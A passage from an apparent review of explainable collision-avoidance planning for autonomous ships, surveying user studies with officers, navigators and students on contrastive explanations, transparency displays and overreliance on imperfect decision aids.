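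| CE-MRS | Reruns the schedule and routes | Times and capabilities | Minutes, speeds, missing equipment |
| CEMA | Simulates traffic with and without the action | Reward components | Time to the goal, other vehicles' movements |
| Hierarchical Causal Abduction | Solves again without one limit | Limits | The limit's own unit, such as degrees |
| ExAMPC | Does not evaluate one | Influence of inputs | Names of inputs |
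| Yoshioka and Hashimoto | Estimates the value of a straight rudder | One value per ship, one for the waypoint | A value with no unit |

The delivery robot comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but intrusiveness is its weak point. The published version of SB-MPC can fail the second condition when several ships are nearby, and the fourth when time or relative speed outweighs distance.

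## What happened when people used these explanations

A planner can meet all four conditions and still produce explanations that don't help anyone decide. Jose and colleagues tried their explanations on four officers. Other researchers have run larger experiments with navigators, students and online workers, but most tested something slightly different.

### The trial with four officers

All four participants held, or had once held, a deck officer's certificate at management level, the level for masters and chief mates. Each session lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers began by explaining what a contrastive explanation is and showing a picture of the screen. The officers then watched videos of four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm weather. Two encounters involved one other vessel, and the other two involved two. Each officer played the supervisor and wrote down whether to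 accept or decline the proposed manoeuvre. They could pause and rewind the video because the trial did not measure how fast they reacted.

All four accepted the proposals in trials 1 and 2. In trial 3, where two vessels approached head-on, three declined because they wanted to call the other vessels and then take the rule-breaking alternative. One of those three also declined in trial 4, but Jose and colleagues don't say why.

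The remaining officer accepted the proposal in trial 3 and said that seeing the alternative had made the decision easier, while three others preferred the alternative. Their preference doesn't count against the explanations, which should help a supervisor choose well, not just accept the proposal. But nobody can say who chose well here, because the trial had no agreed right answers and the simulated vessels held a straight course regardless of what the officers might have wanted to arrange with them.

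Afterwards the officers answered six questions on a scale from 0 (bad) to 10 (good), with 5 as neutral:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How useful are the explanations for supervising the system? | Favourable |
| How useful are they for understanding its reasoning? | Favourable |
| How useful is an alternative in addition to the original route? | Favourable |
| Was the information sufficient for the decision? | Uncertain |
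| How do the explanations affect the ability to react quickly? | Suggest more workload |
| What is your overall preference? | Favourable |

Jose and colleagues suspect that the doubts about whether the explanations were sufficient came partly from the screen, which lacked the electronic chart, radar plotting and camera picture that a navigator expects. The explanations could also be a cause, because each gave one reason in the planner's favour and left out how close the decision was. The ratings don't show how much each cause contributed.

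Comments on workload were mixed. One officer ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. These are opinions, and the officers could stop the video, so they did not have to respond in real time. The simulation used an 8-metre boat, and a third comment was that comparing paths should help more on a large vessel, because it responds slowly and early choices have greater consequences.

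### What four officers cannot settle

No officer worked without the explanations, so the trial can't show whether they changed any decisions. The officers might have accepted the same 12 of 16 proposals after looking only at the map. The researchers also didn't plant any bad proposals to test whether an officer could catch one.

The sample is also too small to show much about officers in general. Even if only half of all officers would accept a given proposal, there would be a one in sixteen chance that four chosen at random would all accept it. Jose and colleagues call the trial exploratory and warn that novelty may have raised the ratings. The briefing may also have raised the ratings, since the people who designed the explanations introduced them to the officers.

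In their conclusion, Jose and colleagues nevertheless call contrastive explanations "an effective and satisfactory method" for supporting supervision. The ratings are decent evidence that these four officers found the explanations satisfactory, but evidence of effectiveness would have to come from the officers' decisions. The researchers themselves say that more work is needed on whether officers became better at accepting or rejecting a manoeuvre.

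The trial provides the least evidence about cost measures, because no officer saw a raw cost. The favourable ratings could be due to the map, the alternative path, the sentence or the choice of units.

### More information on the navigator's screen

In a larger experiment, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) measured understanding directly by asking 34 professional navigators to interpret what a collision avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data they showed.

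The team had set out three layers for such a display in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023). The first shows the decision, for example a 12-degree turn to starboard, with the planned track and the letters "GW" for "give way". The second adds the analysis. It shows the ship on a collision course in red and another relevant ship in orange, with a marker around the own ship to show where it has room to manoeuvre. The third adds the input data, including the state of the sensors.

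With more transparency, the navigators had better situation awareness, meaning they knew more about what was around the ship, what it meant and what would happen next. Their mental workload did not rise, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. The time needed to read that reasoning may explain why the officers in the smaller trial worried about reacting quickly.

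Complex traffic made everything harder at every level of transparency, except that navigators who saw more of the system's reasoning understood complex situations about as well as simple ones. This fits the officer's remark that explanations are most useful with several ships, but the officer meant a different kind of complexity. In the situations that van de Merwe's team developed in 2023, complexity came from obstacles that limited the avoidance manoeuvre, and the own ship was never in conflict with more than one vessel at a time.

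Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, got less consistent results. They tested layers of explanation, including labels, diagrams and simulations of what would happen next, on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. They measured situation awareness with a standard technique, interrupting the simulation to ask questions about the traffic. Participants preferred the layers that helped them look ahead, but the layers did not improve every level of awareness. The researchers also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which is a concern if the supervisor is meant to be a safeguard.

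Both experiments compared screens that showed more information with screens that showed less. Neither depended on naming a foil or picking out one cost term, so they are better evidence for transparency in general than for contrastive explanation.

### Alternatives help people catch a bad plan

The delivery-robot experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues comes closer to a supervisor's decision, and its questions had correct answers. They recruited 106 people through an online marketplace and excluded 7 whose answers showed that they had not understood the task. Each participant got a set of priorities as a price list, such as $1 for every second of travel, and had to judge whether the robot's route was the best one available at those prices. The route was the best one in half the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned with different priorities.

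The control group of 49 people saw the route on a map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw one to three alternative routes with their gains and losses. Across 297 answers, the odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high for those who saw the alternatives (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1).

Sukkerd and colleagues also describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates it, because odds and probabilities are different things. Their regression gives these chances for a typical participant and question:

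| | Robot's route fits the priorities | Robot's route doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Without alternatives | 68% correct | 44% correct |
| With alternatives | 89% correct | 75% correct |

The right-hand column matters most for supervision. Without alternatives, people approved a bad route more often than they caught it, and were about as confident as when the route was good. Showing alternatives, which took only a few sentences and an extra line on a map, raised the detection rate by around 31 percentage points.

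The control group also read costs in minutes and collisions, so this result isn't evidence for translating costs into familiar units. The other group also had a set of routes that the program had already worked out, so they could calculate each route's total cost and compare them, with a calculator if they liked. A ship's supervisor has no such list of routes and costs, and the lowest-cost port turn on SB-MPC's list may not show what an officer would gain by overruling the planner.

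### A score split into types

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) came closest to showing people the raw cost terms. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, they built a simple strategy game in which a trained program chooses which of four objects to attack. They recruited 124 students, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, and divided them into four groups. The first group saw only the game and the score. The second also saw bars showing the program's predicted future score for each action, split into six types such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. The third saw maps of which parts of the input had most influenced the program's predictions, and the fourth saw both the bars and the maps.

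At each of 14 decision points, the students predicted the program's choice before seeing the choice and its explanation. At the end they described how the program worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Students who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither. Students who saw the bars, with or without the maps, also scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that the maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

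The bars also revealed a fault in the program. It predicted heavy penalties for damage to friendly forts even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked its own side at random during training. Only eight students noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars.

The accuracy of people's predictions varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People with both sometimes tried to use everything they had seen, when the right guess was an attack on the weakest enemy. The group with both ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Having both explanations also added more time than the sum of what the bars and the maps each added alone.

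That is a reasonable argument for showing one or two terms, as the ship display does, instead of all seven. But it is weak evidence on whether raw values are unreadable, because the bars showed game points, a familiar unit to students who had watched the program earn 100 for destroying a fort. SB-MPC's value of 13.3 has no such familiar unit.

### The comparison these studies leave out

| Study | People | What some screens had and others lacked | What it tests |
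|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and colleagues | 4 officers | Nothing, since all saw the same | Opinions of explanations with cost measures |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators | Reasoning and input data | More information |
| Madsen and colleagues | Students and navigators | Labels, diagrams, simulations | More information |
| Sukkerd and colleagues | 99 online workers | Alternative routes | Contrastive explanation |
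| Anderson and colleagues | 124 students | Score bars, influence maps | Values split by type |

None of the five studies compared a group given a raw cost with a group given the same information in metres or minutes, so the benefit of translating costs into those units is still an inference.

The experiment would need more people than the ship trial, but a few dozen officers might well be enough. Suppose officers judge 60 per cent of proposals correctly with raw costs and 80 per cent with distances. If every decision came from a different officer, researchers would need about 80 decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. They could recruit fewer officers by having each one judge many encounters, as the 34 navigators did. Some of the proposals would have to be bad.

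### When the advice is wrong

An explanation that persuades people to accept good proposals may also persuade them to accept bad ones. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied this with an aid that works much like a simplified ship planner. The aid scores a left turn and a right turn by adding three penalties, each between 0 and 1, for passing distance, efficiency and the collision rules. It recommends the turn with the lower total. The participants, psychology students working online, knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

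In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand which three factors the aid considers. In the second, with 56 students, half also saw a confidence figure between 65 and 80 per cent beside each recommendation. These are the shares of turn recommendations that they followed:

| Group | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 72% | 68% |
| Second experiment, no confidence figure | 75% | 51% |
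| Second experiment, confidence figure | 76% | 61% |

The students in the first experiment followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice. Confidence figures did not help in the second experiment. The gap between 51 and 61 per cent could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the figures made people more cautious. The figures were also not very informative. On the hardest encounters, the aid showed 65 to 69 per cent confidence but was right only 59 per cent of the time, while on the easiest it showed 75 to 80 per cent and was always right.

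Naming the factors looks more promising. In an earlier study by the same group, the aid ignored the collision rules, and students followed 48 per cent of its correct recommendations to turn left, which goes against the usual rule. Once the aid took the rules into account and the students knew it, that figure rose to 61 per cent, and the share of wrong advice they followed fell from 85 to 68 per cent. These results come from two separate studies, and the aid had changed along with the instructions, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a briefing on the cost terms before a watch takes no time during an encounter, and designers could try it alongside cost measures.

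"Wrong" advice recommended the opposite of the turn that scored best on the three factors together. In the second experiment, ships passed much farther apart when students followed this advice than when they rejected it, so following it wasn't obviously more dangerous.

The experiment also suggests that questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to behaviour. The students' stated trust in the aid correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.45), which leaves about 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The six ratings in the ship trial may be no better at predicting what officers would do.

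*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an explanation that is readable but wrong. Students chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, with advice from an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. A simple display showed how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A detailed display also showed the score the aid gave each vehicle on each factor, and the conditions it had taken into account, such as rain. When the aid recommended the wrong vehicle, it had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect, so the detailed display showed a clear but false score. Students could find the error by comparing the display with the map.

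In the first experiment, with 73 students, the detailed display raised the acceptance of correct advice from 88 to 92 per cent. The students had become more inclined to agree, but no better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected wrong advice least often with the detailed display, although that difference was not statistically significant.

Other evidence is more favourable. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their experiments with this task, the detailed display improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews and a meta-analysis with similar results. Pharmer and colleagues add that the meta-analysis, by Sargent and others, also found that people depend more on transparent automation. Greater dependence is an advantage if the system is usually right, but it is harmful when the system is wrong.

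Whether transparency helps may depend on how much the system does by itself. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant control. Transparency helped operators in the two experiments where automation ran individual components, but not in the third, where automation took over whole procedures. A planner that proposes a complete manoeuvre is arguably closer to the automation in the third experiment.

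None of these experiments tested explanations that misreport why the planner preferred a turn, an error the ship templates can produce. The false scores in the vehicle task matched what the aid had calculated. A template sentence, however, can give CPA distance as the reason for a turn when the real reason was time or relative speed. An officer who checked that sentence against the radar would find the distances correct and might trust the planner more.

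### Explanations on request

The officers in the ship trial disagreed about when explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues suggest providing them only when a supervisor asks. The game experiment gives this some support, because at 4 of the 14 decision points, at least three quarters of the students without explanations predicted the program's choice, so explanations had little to add there. Anderson and colleagues also recommend explanations on demand, to spare people who don't need them.

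Tatasciore and colleagues tested the idea by letting students choose between the simple and the detailed display. The students chose the detailed one on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, which had 88 participants. About one student in five never chose it. Students who had the choice did not make more accurate decisions than with a fixed display, and in the first experiment they reported a higher workload, perhaps because choosing was an extra task.

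The students asked for detail when a mission looked difficult. The missions where they asked for it had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the rest. They chose the detailed display on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones. The difference was not significant, although a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus.

A supervisor who behaved the same way would ask for reasons in a crowded channel but approve a simple-looking turn without them, even if the planner had nearly chosen something else. Designers could show the explanation automatically whenever the proposal and the foil have similar total costs, and let the supervisor ask for it otherwise. This would still miss cases where the planner clearly preferred its proposal because of a false picture of the traffic.
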